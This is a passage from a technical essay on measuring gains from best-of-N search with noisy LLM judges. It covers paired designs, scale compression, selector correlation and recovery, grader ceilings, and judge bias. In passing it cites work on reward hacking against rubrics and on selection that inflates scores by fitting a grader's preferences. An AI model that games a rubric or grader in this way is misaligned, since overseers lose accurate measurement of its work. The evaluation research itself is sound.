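Two of Han and Kim's judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each reliably identified the users' favorite in 22 of 23 pairs of systems with only 25 verdicts. Another judge, GPT-6 Luna, failed to do so in 16 of the 23 pairs at every sample size tried, up to 100 verdicts. Its win rates in those pairs were either too close to 50% or on the wrong side of it. Where they were on the wrong side, more verdicts would only make the wrong result look more certain.

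### What pairing by prompt saves

Some requests are harder than others. A letter for a pharmacist with ten years of hospital experience will probably get better marks than one for a pharmacist with none, whichever system writes it. These differences widen the error bar if the two systems answer different requests. The researcher can remove them by giving both systems the same requests and subtracting one system's mark from the other's on each request.

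Suppose request difficulty has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, draft quality within a request has one of 0.5, and grading error has one of 1. The variance of one mark is 2.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.5, and the variance of the difference between marks on separate requests is twice that, or 7. Detecting a half-point gain with 80% power then takes about 220 requests for each system. Testing both systems on the same requests removes the 2.25 from each mark's variance, so the variance of the difference falls to 2.5 and about 79 requests are enough.

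When the two systems' marks are equally variable, the general rule is:

paired variance = unpaired variance × (1 − correlation between the two systems' marks)

In an example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller gives the saving as one third, but the paper's own formula gives one half. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends comparing systems within each item, because this cancels the noise they share.

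Pairing cannot cancel the grader's separate errors on the two letters. With a perfect grader, the paired study would need about 16 requests instead of 79. Head-to-head comparisons of letters written for the same request are already paired, so pairing can't further reduce the sample sizes in the win-rate table.

The reductions are also large on real benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the smallest significant difference between two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing or averaging, it is 11 percentage points. Either pairing or averaging several answers to each problem reduces it to 8, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

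Wang also shows that pairing and averaging can reveal a difference hidden by noise. Two versions of a model, trained from the same starting point, took a test of 500 software problems. An unpaired analysis did not detect a difference between them. Comparing them problem by problem gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold, and averaging over five consecutive stages of training raised it to 3.5. The noise came from variation in the models' answers rather than from a grader, but the same statistics apply.

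### More prompts or more ratings

Having several people grade each letter also reduces noise, but spending the same money on new requests usually gives a more precise estimate of the average gain.

In the paired example, 0.5 of the variance comes from differences between drafts and 2 from grading error. If each letter gets K grades, the variance of the average gain over n requests is:

(0.5 + 2/K) / n

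Suppose the budget allows 240 grades for each system.

| Requests | Grades per letter | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 0.29 points |
| 80 | 3 | 0.34 points |
| 24 | 10 | 0.48 points |
| 24 | Unlimited | 0.40 points |

Grading 24 requests an unlimited number of times gives a less precise result than grading 240 requests once each. Extra grades reduce only the grading error, while extra requests also average out chance differences in draft quality. Miller describes the same limit for repeated answers to the same questions. In an example with right-or-wrong scores and questions spread evenly in difficulty, a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, but unlimited answers reduce it by only two thirds.

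Dorner and Hardt prove a similar result for right-or-wrong labels. With a large enough budget, the best way to identify the better of two classifiers is to collect one label on each of many items. They also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically for smaller budgets and found no exception.

A majority vote of three labels per comparison is more accurate than a single label, but it increases the measured gap by at most a factor of 1.5. Tripling the number of comparisons instead improves precision by a factor of about 1.73 (√3). For the 82%-accurate experts, collecting three labels per comparison would reduce the number of comparisons needed from 467 to 281, but increase the number of labels from 467 to about 842.

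The theorem can fail if labeling errors favor the worse classifier or if new items are expensive. The expense may well matter for search, because each new request needs 16 more drafts and perhaps a professional to write it. With the variances above, if adding a request costs as much as four pairs of grades, the best plan is to grade each letter about four times.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) often recommend more than ten ratings per item, but mainly for measures that compare the full spread of ratings. A researcher would need such a measure to find out whether a new ending divides readers, but not to estimate the average gain. Pandita and colleagues simulated model comparisons based on five sets of human ratings. When they measured accuracy against the most common rating, one or two ratings per item worked best for four of the five sets.

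Repeated grading is also useful when the verdict on one particular pair matters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, although the median was only 4% to 6% because a few pairs produced most of the disagreement. A majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run result. A selector choosing between two letters might need those 11 runs, but a researcher estimating an average gain would usually do better to judge 11 different pairs once each.

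### Graders who avoid the ends of the scale

So far, each extra point of quality has added one point to the expected grade. But a cautious grader may give a poor letter 5 and a superb one 8 when their true levels are 2 and 9. This is scale compression. If the expected grade rises by b points for each point of quality, then:

measured gain = b × true gain

In this example b is 3/7, so a half-point improvement appears as about 0.2 points. Unlike noise, compression shrinks a gain in raw points, whatever the sample size.

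Researchers have often reported this pattern in model judges. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which the judges avoided extreme ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared model and human scores for essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which are marked from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below, so the gap between the two groups was 278 points narrower in the judges' scores.

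Some of this narrowing may come from noise in the human marks. Some of the essays with the highest human marks got them partly by luck, and any second grader would tend to score those essays lower. On four other sets of essays, the judges compressed the scale on two, showed no compression on one and stretched the scale on the fourth, a set of long narratives.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured the slope using essays that two people had rated on several traits. For each extra point in the human label, the judges' scores rose by 0.14 to 0.54 points, depending on the trait. The slope for predicting one person's rating from the other's was between 0.44 and 0.54.

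Even the human slopes are well below 1, because noise in a label lowers any slope measured against it. If the two people's errors were independent, a single rating had a reliability of about 0.5 and the combined label about 0.67, by the Spearman–Brown formula. A judge with no compression would then have a slope of about 0.67. Dividing the judges' slopes by 0.67 gives roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so a true half-point gain would appear as a gain of 0.1 to 0.4 points.

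Human raters also compress scales. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, a 2025 study of biased answers, human ratings covered a narrower range than the model judge's. They were higher than the judge's ratings at the low end and slightly lower at the high end.

Compression makes a gain look less important, but it doesn't always make the gain harder to detect. If a grader's random errors shrink in the same proportion as the grade differences that reflect quality, the standardized effect stays the same. Head-to-head verdicts also stay the same if the grader still puts the letters in the right order. Compression does more harm when grades must be whole numbers, because more letters of different quality get the same mark. A gain of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale may therefore be a small improvement or a larger one that the grader compressed. To tell which, the researcher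 needs to know the grader's slope on similar work.

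## When a noisy selector prevents the gain

Noise in the final grading leaves the expected gain in points unchanged, but the same noise in the search's selector reduces it. Suppose a recruiter picks one of the pharmacist's 16 drafts and happens to overrate a dull one. The pharmacist then receives the dull letter, and no later grading can recover the better draft. If this happens often enough, the curve is flat because the returned letters really are hardly better than a first draft.

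### How much a noisy selector can gain

Let σ be the standard deviation of true quality among drafts for one prompt, and let ρ be the within-prompt correlation, which is the correlation between the selector's scores and true quality among those drafts. If scores and quality both follow a bell curve, a draft that scores z standard deviations above the average for its prompt is, on average, only ρ × z × σ better than the average draft, because part of its high score was luck.

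Best-of-N returns the draft with the highest score. Write e(N) for the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. The first letter is a random draft, so its expected quality is simply the average. Therefore:

expected true gain = ρ × e(N) × σ

The table gives this gain in units of σ.

| Within-prompt correlation | 4 drafts | 16 drafts | 64 drafts |
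|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.24 | 1.64 |
| 1.00 (perfect selection) | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

Recovery is the share of the gain from perfect selection that a selector achieves. Under these assumptions it equals ρ for every pool size, so a weak selector loses the same share of the gain however many drafts it chooses from. Adding drafts is a poor way to make up the loss because e(N) grows so slowly. With a correlation of 0.27, a selector would need more than 8,000 drafts to match the gain a perfect selector gets from four.

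If a score is true quality plus independent random error, ρ is the square root of the selector's reliability. When draft quality has a standard deviation of half a point, the recruiter's reliability is 0.20, as calculated earlier, so ρ is 0.45. Using the recruiter's scores to choose among 16 drafts therefore gains 0.39 points, compared with 0.88 for a perfect selector.

Marking each draft four times and averaging the marks would raise ρ to 0.71 and the gain to 0.62 points, if the errors are independent. Using the same 64 marks to grade 64 drafts once each would gain only 0.52 points. Repeated marking can therefore help more during the search than in the final grading.

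A weak selector also makes the gain harder to detect. With a correlation of 0.27, the gain from 16 drafts is 0.24 points. If the difference between the two systems' marks on a request has a variance of 2.5, as in the earlier example of pairing, a study needs about 345 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, compared with about 25 for the gain from perfect selection. A small study of a weak selector can therefore easily report a flat curve when there is a small gain.

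### Why overall agreement overstates a selector's skill

Researchers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across all answers to all prompts. This mixes the ability to tell which prompts generally get good answers with the ability to rank answers to the same prompt, and only the second helps a selector. A judge can correctly give higher scores to answers to an easy question than to answers to a confusing one, and still be poor at picking the best of four answers to the easy question.

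Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the two separately on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models: two from a 70-billion-parameter model, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg treated the scores supplied with the dataset as true quality, although they are only a proxy.

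GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, and its recovery was 21.0%.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Given these shares, differences between answers to the same prompt contribute only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers.

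Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, even though GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing the original four answers. This is the range-restriction problem again. A judge's published agreement is weak evidence of how well it will select in best-of-N unless the test used answers as similar as the drafts in a real pool.

Landesberg repeated the comparison with five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts:

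| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 (the 5,000 prompts) | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21.0% |

The formula predicts that the last two columns will match, and they do to within six percentage points for every judge. That is surprisingly close, since the formula assumes scores follow a bell curve and the judges' scores had many ties.

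On RewardBench2, a benchmark for graders, a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 recovered 86.7% of the gain, but GPT-4.1-nano, tested against GPT-5.2's scores, had a correlation of 0.29 and recovered only 2%. Correlation summarizes how a judge ranks all the answers, whereas best-of-N depends on which answer it ranks first. A judge will therefore recover more than its correlation suggests if it reliably spots the best answer but muddles the others, and less if it sorts the bad answers well but ties the good ones.

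Landesberg's closest match to ordinary best-of-N was a pilot in which one Llama model wrote all four answers, GPT-4.1-mini chose among them and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. With only 24 prompts, the margin of error on recovery is more than 30 percentage points under the formula's assumptions, so the result is compatible with both no gain and the 29% that the formula predicts.

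### How ties waste a judge's knowledge

In the main test, GPT-5 could score answers with any whole number from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16.1%. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the selector chose among them at random.

A tie may mean that the judge sees no difference, or that it sees one too small to change the score. Landesberg tested this by showing GPT-5 two answers side by side and asking which was better. Across 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Among pairs that had tied under separate scoring but differed in the reference scores, GPT-5 now nearly always made a choice, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Much of the missing skill had been there all along. (The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a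 deliberately bad answer, which raises recovery under both methods.)

With four answers, comparing pairs did worse than scoring each answer separately. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% when it compared all six pairs. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery fell from 79.8% to 68.6%. Comparing pairs also used more than twice as many tokens.

These tests are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21.0% in the main test that the two tests probably differ in something besides sample size, such as the reference scores. The small tests still show that pairwise judging is not always better. A larger analysis of four-answer prompts favored pairwise judging, with recovery rising from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had a complete set of comparisons.

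Averaging repeated scores also breaks ties. On 500 prompts, averaging five GPT-5 scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29% and raised the share of correct choices from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescaling the scores improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the judges but hardly affected recovery, because a rescaling that preserves the order of the answers cannot help a selector choose between them.

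### Where the curve levels off

In the bell-curve model, the gain keeps growing slowly as the pool gets larger, but on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, an imperfect selector can make the gain stop growing.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this with computer programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write solutions to the HumanEval problems and used the benchmark's own tests as the selector. They then used HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests, to determine which programs worked. Some faulty programs passed the original tests, and writing more programs doesn't lower the proportion of faulty ones among those that pass. For many weaker models, this capped accuracy below what GPT-4o achieved in a single attempt.

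When Stroebl and colleagues also added a penalty for returning a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation cost nothing. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be faulty. A similar penalty makes sense for the pharmacist, who could lose more from a letter with an invented qualification than from a plain one.

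*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the cap for any selector that gives scores. For the cover letters, suppose that each one is either good enough to send or not. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of good letters that score above a bar against the share of bad letters that do, for every possible bar. The highest bars, which almost no letters pass, are near the origin. The slope at the origin is how many times as likely a good letter is as a bad one to get a top score.

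With a huge pool, the returned letter always has one of these top scores. If a share π of all drafts is good, and no bar lets through good letters alone, then:

limiting accuracy = slope × π / (slope × π + 1 − π)

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 drafts are good and the slope is 4. If 1% of the 800 bad drafts get a top score, then 4% of the 200 good ones do too, which makes eight of each. The selector therefore returns a good draft half the time, however many drafts the model writes, even though a pool of 16 contains at least one good draft 97% of the time.

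The slope at the origin has little effect on small pools. The three selectors below are hypothetical, and each gives a draft either a high or a low score. In every case, 20% of drafts are good and the selector breaks ties at random.

| Good letters with a high score | Bad letters with a high score | Accuracy with 1 draft | 2 drafts | 4 drafts | 16 drafts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20% | 28% | 32% | 33% | 33% |
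| 67% | 17% | 20% | 28% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 28% | 42% | 84% | 100% |

A researcher who stopped at two drafts could not tell these selectors apart, because the gain from one draft to two depends only on π and the area under the whole ROC curve, which is 0.75 for all three. The third selector misses half of the good letters but never gives a bad one a high score, which makes it well suited to a large pool.

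Testing a few more drafts doesn't solve the problem. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any selector whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of drafts, there are other selectors that perform almost identically up to that number but whose accuracy eventually goes to zero or to 100%. Suppose one draft in a million contains a strange phrase, and the selector gives any draft with that phrase its highest possible score. Sixteen drafts will almost never include the phrase, but a billion almost certainly will, and the result will then depend entirely on whether letters with that phrase are good.

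The zero limit is possible only if some of the selector's higher scores mean a lower chance of being right. Even if a researcher can rule that out, a curve that has leveled off below 100% may still rise to 100% later.

The divergence also appears with real models. On one grade-school mathematics problem from the GSM8K benchmark, different selectors gave almost the same accuracy when choosing among up to three answers, but their accuracy differed with more. Across the full benchmark, two Qwen3 models of different sizes were equally good selectors at small budgets but differed at larger ones.

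*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a condition under which small budgets look better than large ones. The selector accepts or rejects each answer and returns one of the accepted answers at random. At small budgets its wrong acceptances hardly matter, so it performs like a perfect selector except that it rejects some good answers. The loss from wrong acceptances is at most the number of answers multiplied by the chance that the selector accepts a wrong one. If that chance is 1%, the loss is at most four percentage points with four answers, but the bound rises to 64 points with 64 answers. At large budgets, the success rate levels off at the share of accepted answers that are right.

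Voting can level off in the same way. In data that Iyengar analyzed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, given enough attempts, produced at least one correct answer to 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but choosing the most common answer gave an accuracy of only about 43%.

Asking more judges to vote on each answer helps only if they make different mistakes. On 500 of these competition problems, at least six of eight model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Raising the number of judge calls from one to nine changed success by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change added 1.2 points with four candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64. The benefit of repeated marking in the recruiter example therefore depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent.

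Selectors also need retesting when the model that writes the answers changes. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that faulty programs make up a smaller share of the accepted ones when the model is stronger. The two findings are compatible because a strong model writes far fewer faulty programs.

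In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) likewise find a range in which letting the search depart further from the model's usual answers brings no more improvement. For accept-or-reject selectors, they show that the shortfall from the best possible result decreases linearly as sensitivity + specificity − 1 rises. When a noisy grader scores the study's final results, the measured change in pass rate is the true change scaled down by this same quantity.

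### When more drafts make the answer worse

Random error makes a selector less effective, but in the bell-curve model it cannot make the expected gain negative as long as ρ is above zero. Selecting for the wrong goal can make the expected gain negative.

Suppose recruiters prefer letters with a formality of 5 on a ten-point scale, and the model's drafts average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The selector gives its highest score to a formality of 8, so in practice it returns the most formal draft in the pool. That draft's average formality is 4.8 with 16 drafts, 5.3 with 64 and 6.2 with 1,000. As the pool grows, the letters first get closer to what recruiters want and then become too formal.

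*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) analyzes a mathematical version of this situation. A model proposes several numerical answers, and a judge prefers those closest to its own target, which may differ from the true one. When the two targets are close, the error keeps falling as the number of answers grows, but when they are far enough apart, adding answers beyond an optimal number can increase the error.

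Halder and Pehlevan saw the same pattern when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered problems from GSM8K. When Mistral-7B-Instruct judged the answers using simple instructions, results were best with a limited number of answers. With a judge trained to check each step of a math solution, the error fell almost continuously as the number of answers grew. They present these experiments as qualitative support because a real judge has no single numerical target.

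Choosing less strictly can help when the judge's target is wrong. In one model, the system gives high-scoring answers better odds instead of always taking the top one. A moderate preference for high scores can then beat a strict one, because a strict preference relies fully on the judge's mistakes as well as its correct scores.

### When the selector also measures the gain

The opposite error is a curve that rises when there is little or no gain. It can occur when a researcher reports the same score they used to select the letter, as in the earlier example of 16 equally good letters. The bell-curve model shows how much this inflates the score.

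When scores are true quality plus independent error, the reported gain in points is 1/ρ² times the true gain, where ρ is the within-prompt correlation between scores and true quality. If ρ is 0.27, the reported gain is almost 14 times the true gain.

A second grading by the same grader removes only part of this inflation. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points among the drafts, the grader's liking for a particular style also has one of 0.5, and random error has one of 1. If the three are unrelated, choosing among 16 drafts gives:

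| How the researcher measures the returned letter | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Reuses the score that selected it | 2.16 points |
| Asks the same grader to score it again | 0.72 points |
| Asks a grader who does not share the liking | 0.36 points |

Only the last figure equals the true gain. The second is twice as large because it still includes the grader's liking for the style.

Stroebl and colleagues point out that their study would have missed the faulty programs if the original HumanEval tests had been both the selector and the benchmark, because every program that passed would have counted as correct.

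Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes scientific hypotheses, is a less clear-cut case. The system's own evaluations determine the hypotheses' Elo ratings. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) divides the hypotheses for 203 research goals into ten periods by when they were created, and reports that both the highest rating and the average of the top ten rose as the system used more computation.

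The paper presents the rise as evidence of better hypotheses but warns that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth. The ratings could rise because the later hypotheses are better science, because they fit the automatic evaluator's preferences more closely, or both. Outside experts separately assessed hypotheses on 11 biomedical problems, but to check the rise itself, they would need to compare early and late hypotheses without knowing which were which.

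Elo ratings can climb steeply through selection alone. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the fact that independent sampling gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation. If one person draws ten letters and another draws one, the best of the 11 is ten times as likely to be one of the first person's as to be the second person's. Odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points. The argument works for any consistent ranking, so a grader that always prefers the longer letter would award the same 400 points.

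### Better selectors on the same kinds of tasks

If poor selection is limiting the gain from search, a better selector should raise the results even if the model that writes the answers does not improve. Kwok and colleagues tested this mainly on programming, mathematics and medical-record tasks, where the final scoring does not depend on taste.

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. An ordinary judge reports only one score, usually the most probable, and discards the probabilities. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the scores, weighted by their probabilities, so a judge that splits its probability between 4 and 5 can give 4.6 to one attempt and 4.3 to another. They also average over repeated runs and separate criteria.

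In one of their examples, a judge scored two attempts to speed up a slow database query, only one of which was correct. Using whole numbers from 1 to 5, it tied them in 88 of 100 runs and preferred the correct one in the other 12. Breaking the ties by coin flip would give 56% accuracy. Averaging over the judge's probabilities for each score put the correct attempt first in 69 runs, and using a 20-point scale raised this to 77. The probabilities were more useful than the scores the judge wrote down, as Landesberg's pairwise test also suggested.

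On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that a model does by typing computer commands, the ordinary judge gave equal scores to 26.7% of pairs, while the new method had no ties. One run of the new method was about as accurate as the average of 16 runs of the ordinary judge.

Better selection also improved the final results. SWE-Bench Lite consists of real software problems, and AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

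| Method of choosing | SWE-Bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 23.5 | 71.5 | 52.0 |
| Judge scores each attempt | 29.7 | 83.3 | 63.5 |
| Judge compares pairs | 31.0 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| Kwok and colleagues' method | 33.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 |

If a selector chose at random, the expected result would stay at the first row's value however many attempts the model made. All the real selectors did better than chance, so the experiment shows rising curves becoming steeper, but not a flat curve starting to rise. Kwok and colleagues also used their method to choose each action as a model worked through a task. On TauBench, which tests tool use, the success rate rose from 48.7% with one candidate action per step to 54.0% with three and 55.7% with nine.

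Even the improved selector left much of the available gain unused. On Terminal-Bench V2, a single attempt by GPT-5.5 succeeded 83.1% of the time, and at least one of five attempts succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. The selector reached 86.5%, recovering 38% of the available gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, where three different models each supplied one attempt, the corresponding figures were 76.1%, 84.4% and 78.2%, so the selector recovered 25%. These recoveries are similar to those of Landesberg's weaker judges, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. If the study had reported only the selected results, the gain on SWE-Bench Verified would have looked like 2.1 percentage points, although a perfect selector could have gained 8.3 from the same attempts.

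## When the work is better than the grader can tell

A better selector gives the pharmacist a better letter, but a study reports the improvement only if the measuring grader can detect it. Grading enough requests averages out random errors in the grades, but it does not remove a grader ceiling, which is the level of quality above which a grader cannot tell better work from worse. If the first draft already reaches that level, a recruiter could grade ten thousand pairs of letters and still report no gain.

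### What puts a ceiling on a grader

The grading scale may be too short to show an improvement. If a recruiter gives the first draft 10 out of 10, the returned letter can't score higher. More ratings help only if the recruiter sometimes gives such letters less than full marks. Suppose two letters deserve 10 and 11 on a longer scale, and the recruiter's marks vary with a standard deviation of one point but are capped at 10. The letters will average about 9.6 and 9.9, so about a third of the difference remains. For letters that deserve 12 and 13, almost none of it does.

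Coarse scores also hide differences further down the scale. In Landesberg's test, for example, GPT-5 gave many answers the same score. Averaging more ratings can help because graders are inconsistent. Suppose two letters deserve 8.1 and 8.4. A consistent recruiter who rounds to whole numbers gives both an 8 every time. If the recruiter's impressions vary by about half a point, the letters sometimes get a 7 or a 9, and their averages over many readings are close to 8.1 and 8.4.

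A rubric (a list of scoring criteria) may leave out whatever improved. Suppose the criteria are that the letter names the hospital, mentions relevant experience and has no spelling mistakes. Any competent draft would meet all three, so describing the same experience more convincingly would earn nothing extra. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that yes-or-no criteria separate poor answers from acceptable ones but are worse at separating good from excellent. A rubric may also reward one kind of improvement more than others. In the rubrics examined in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most of the weight went to criteria that check whether an answer contains something, so removing a false claim might earn little.

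Training against a rubric runs into the same problem. As the model improves, a fixed rubric stops distinguishing between answers that already meet it, according to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026). *RuACT* (2026) splits a criterion that every answer passes into narrower ones and keeps up to three that only some answers pass. But the narrower criteria all come from the original one, so they may not help if the rubric never mentioned the quality that improved.

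A gain in one quality on the rubric can be hard to detect if the judge gives only an overall verdict. Motwani and colleagues calculate that, in a close comparison with K equally weighted criteria, an overall verdict carries about 1/K² as much information about one criterion as a separate verdict on that criterion would. With ten criteria, a study of originality that relied on overall verdicts would need roughly 100 times as many comparisons as one that judged originality separately, though enough comparisons would eventually reveal the gain.

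Finally, the grader may lack the skill to tell better work from worse. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematical experts mark 1,860 steps in solutions that leading models wrote to recent competition problems, most of which asked for proofs. They had 29 models check the same steps. The weaker models accepted nearly every step. The published averages imply that Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. By the earlier formula for pass rates, if the share of correct steps rose by 10 percentage points, Llama's grades would show a rise of less than one point, and GPT-5's would show about seven. Repeating the check with Llama would not reveal errors it consistently misses.

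| Cause of the ceiling | Would more ratings help? | Would a finer scale help? | Would a different grader help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No room at the top | Partly, if the grader sometimes gives less than the top mark | Yes, if it extends upward | Not with the same scale |
| Coarse scores | Yes, if the grader's impressions vary | Yes | Not with the same scale |
| Rubric leaves out the improvement | No | No | Only if free to go beyond the rubric |
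| Grader lacks the skill | No | No | Yes, if more skilled |

Asking which of two letters is better, as Landesberg did, can solve both problems with the scale.

With best-of-N, a ceiling on the measuring grader's scores can hide a gain only if the selector can distinguish between letters above that ceiling. If the same model selects and measures, with the same instructions and scale, it can't tell those letters apart during the search either, so there is no gain to hide. A hidden gain is more plausible when an expert selects and a lay panel measures, or when the selector compares drafts side by side and the measuring grader marks them out of ten. Revision doesn't need such a selector, because a model can improve a letter without anyone choosing between versions.

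### A judge that ranks better models lower

A grader with too little skill can also score an improvement as a loss. Suppose a judge model grades ten yes-or-no questions by answering them itself and giving a point for each answer that matches its own. It gets questions 1 to 7 right and 8 to 10 wrong. Models A, B and C all get questions 1 to 7 right, and they get one, two and three of the remaining questions right, respectively. Their true scores are 8, 9 and 10, but the judge gives them 9, 8 and 7 because it marks correct answers to the last three questions as wrong and incorrect ones as right.

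| Model | Questions it gets right | True score | Answers that match the judge's | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–8 | 8 | 1–7, 9 and 10 | 9 |
| B | 1–9 | 9 | 1–7 and 10 | 8 |
| C | 1–10 | 10 | 1–7 | 7 |

With only two possible answers, a model that gets question 8 right must disagree with the judge, and a model that gets it wrong must agree. Each extra correct answer therefore costs a point. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when the judge's correct answers are a subset of those of every model it grades:

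judge's score = judge's accuracy + 1 − model's accuracy

For model A, this is 0.7 + 1 − 0.8 = 0.9. If a search improved A's answers to B's level, the judge's results would show them getting worse.

With more than two possible answers, the reversal may not be complete, because two models can give different wrong answers. But when the judge gets a question wrong, it still gives points only to models that make the same mistake.

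Real models only approximate this pattern, although the paper cites earlier research in which the better of two classifiers got right most of what the weaker one did. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt also tested model judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They simulated a series of better models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers, then used GPT-4's answers as the key. GPT-4 was 84% accurate, but grading against its answers badly distorted the ranking. Using Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate, also distorted the ranking of ten leading real models but did not fully reverse it.

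### Why high agreement doesn't rule out bias

Researchers often justify their choice of judge by reporting how often it agrees with experts. This rate measures how often the judge errs, but not in which direction. In the following invented example, the judge agrees with experts on 90 of the 100 letters from each system.

| System | Letters that are truly good | The judge's ten errors | Letters the judge passes |
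|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 60 | Passes ten bad letters | 70 |
| Search | 75 | Fails ten good letters | 65 |

The judge's scores show a loss of five letters when the true change is a gain of 15. This could happen if the judge misses common faults in the plainer letters and marks unusual strengths in the better ones as faults.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt show that if a judge agrees with experts at rate r, its score for a system can be wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. The agreement rate alone therefore guarantees a correct ranking of two systems only when their true scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − r), which is 20 percentage points at 90% agreement. To guarantee a correct ranking of two systems that differ by two points, the judge would need to agree with experts more than 99% of the time.

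That is the worst case. When errors are random, a much less accurate judge can be good enough. In another MMLU test, a simulated judge was right only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, yet it preserved the ranking almost perfectly. Researchers studying search therefore need to know whether their judge makes different kinds of errors on the first letter and on the one the search returns.

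### How many expert labels a judge can save

One way to correct a biased judge is to have it grade everything and have experts grade a random sample. The researcher then estimates the judge's average error from the sample and removes it:

corrected score = judge's average score + average of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) in the sample

The correction removes the bias, but the sample must be large enough to estimate the error precisely. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's and experts' verdicts on one system's answers, the method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that no other unbiased method using the same random samples of right-or-wrong verdicts can do better.

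They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with experts at least half the time but no more often than the system it grades is right. The factor is then at most two, so the researcher still needs at least half as many expert labels as without the judge.

For example, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge with 90% agreement makes ten grading errors. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers along with ten right ones. That makes ρ² about 0.44, so a study that needed 1,000 expert labels still needs about 556. A good system makes so few mistakes that a judge that makes just as many can't reliably identify them.

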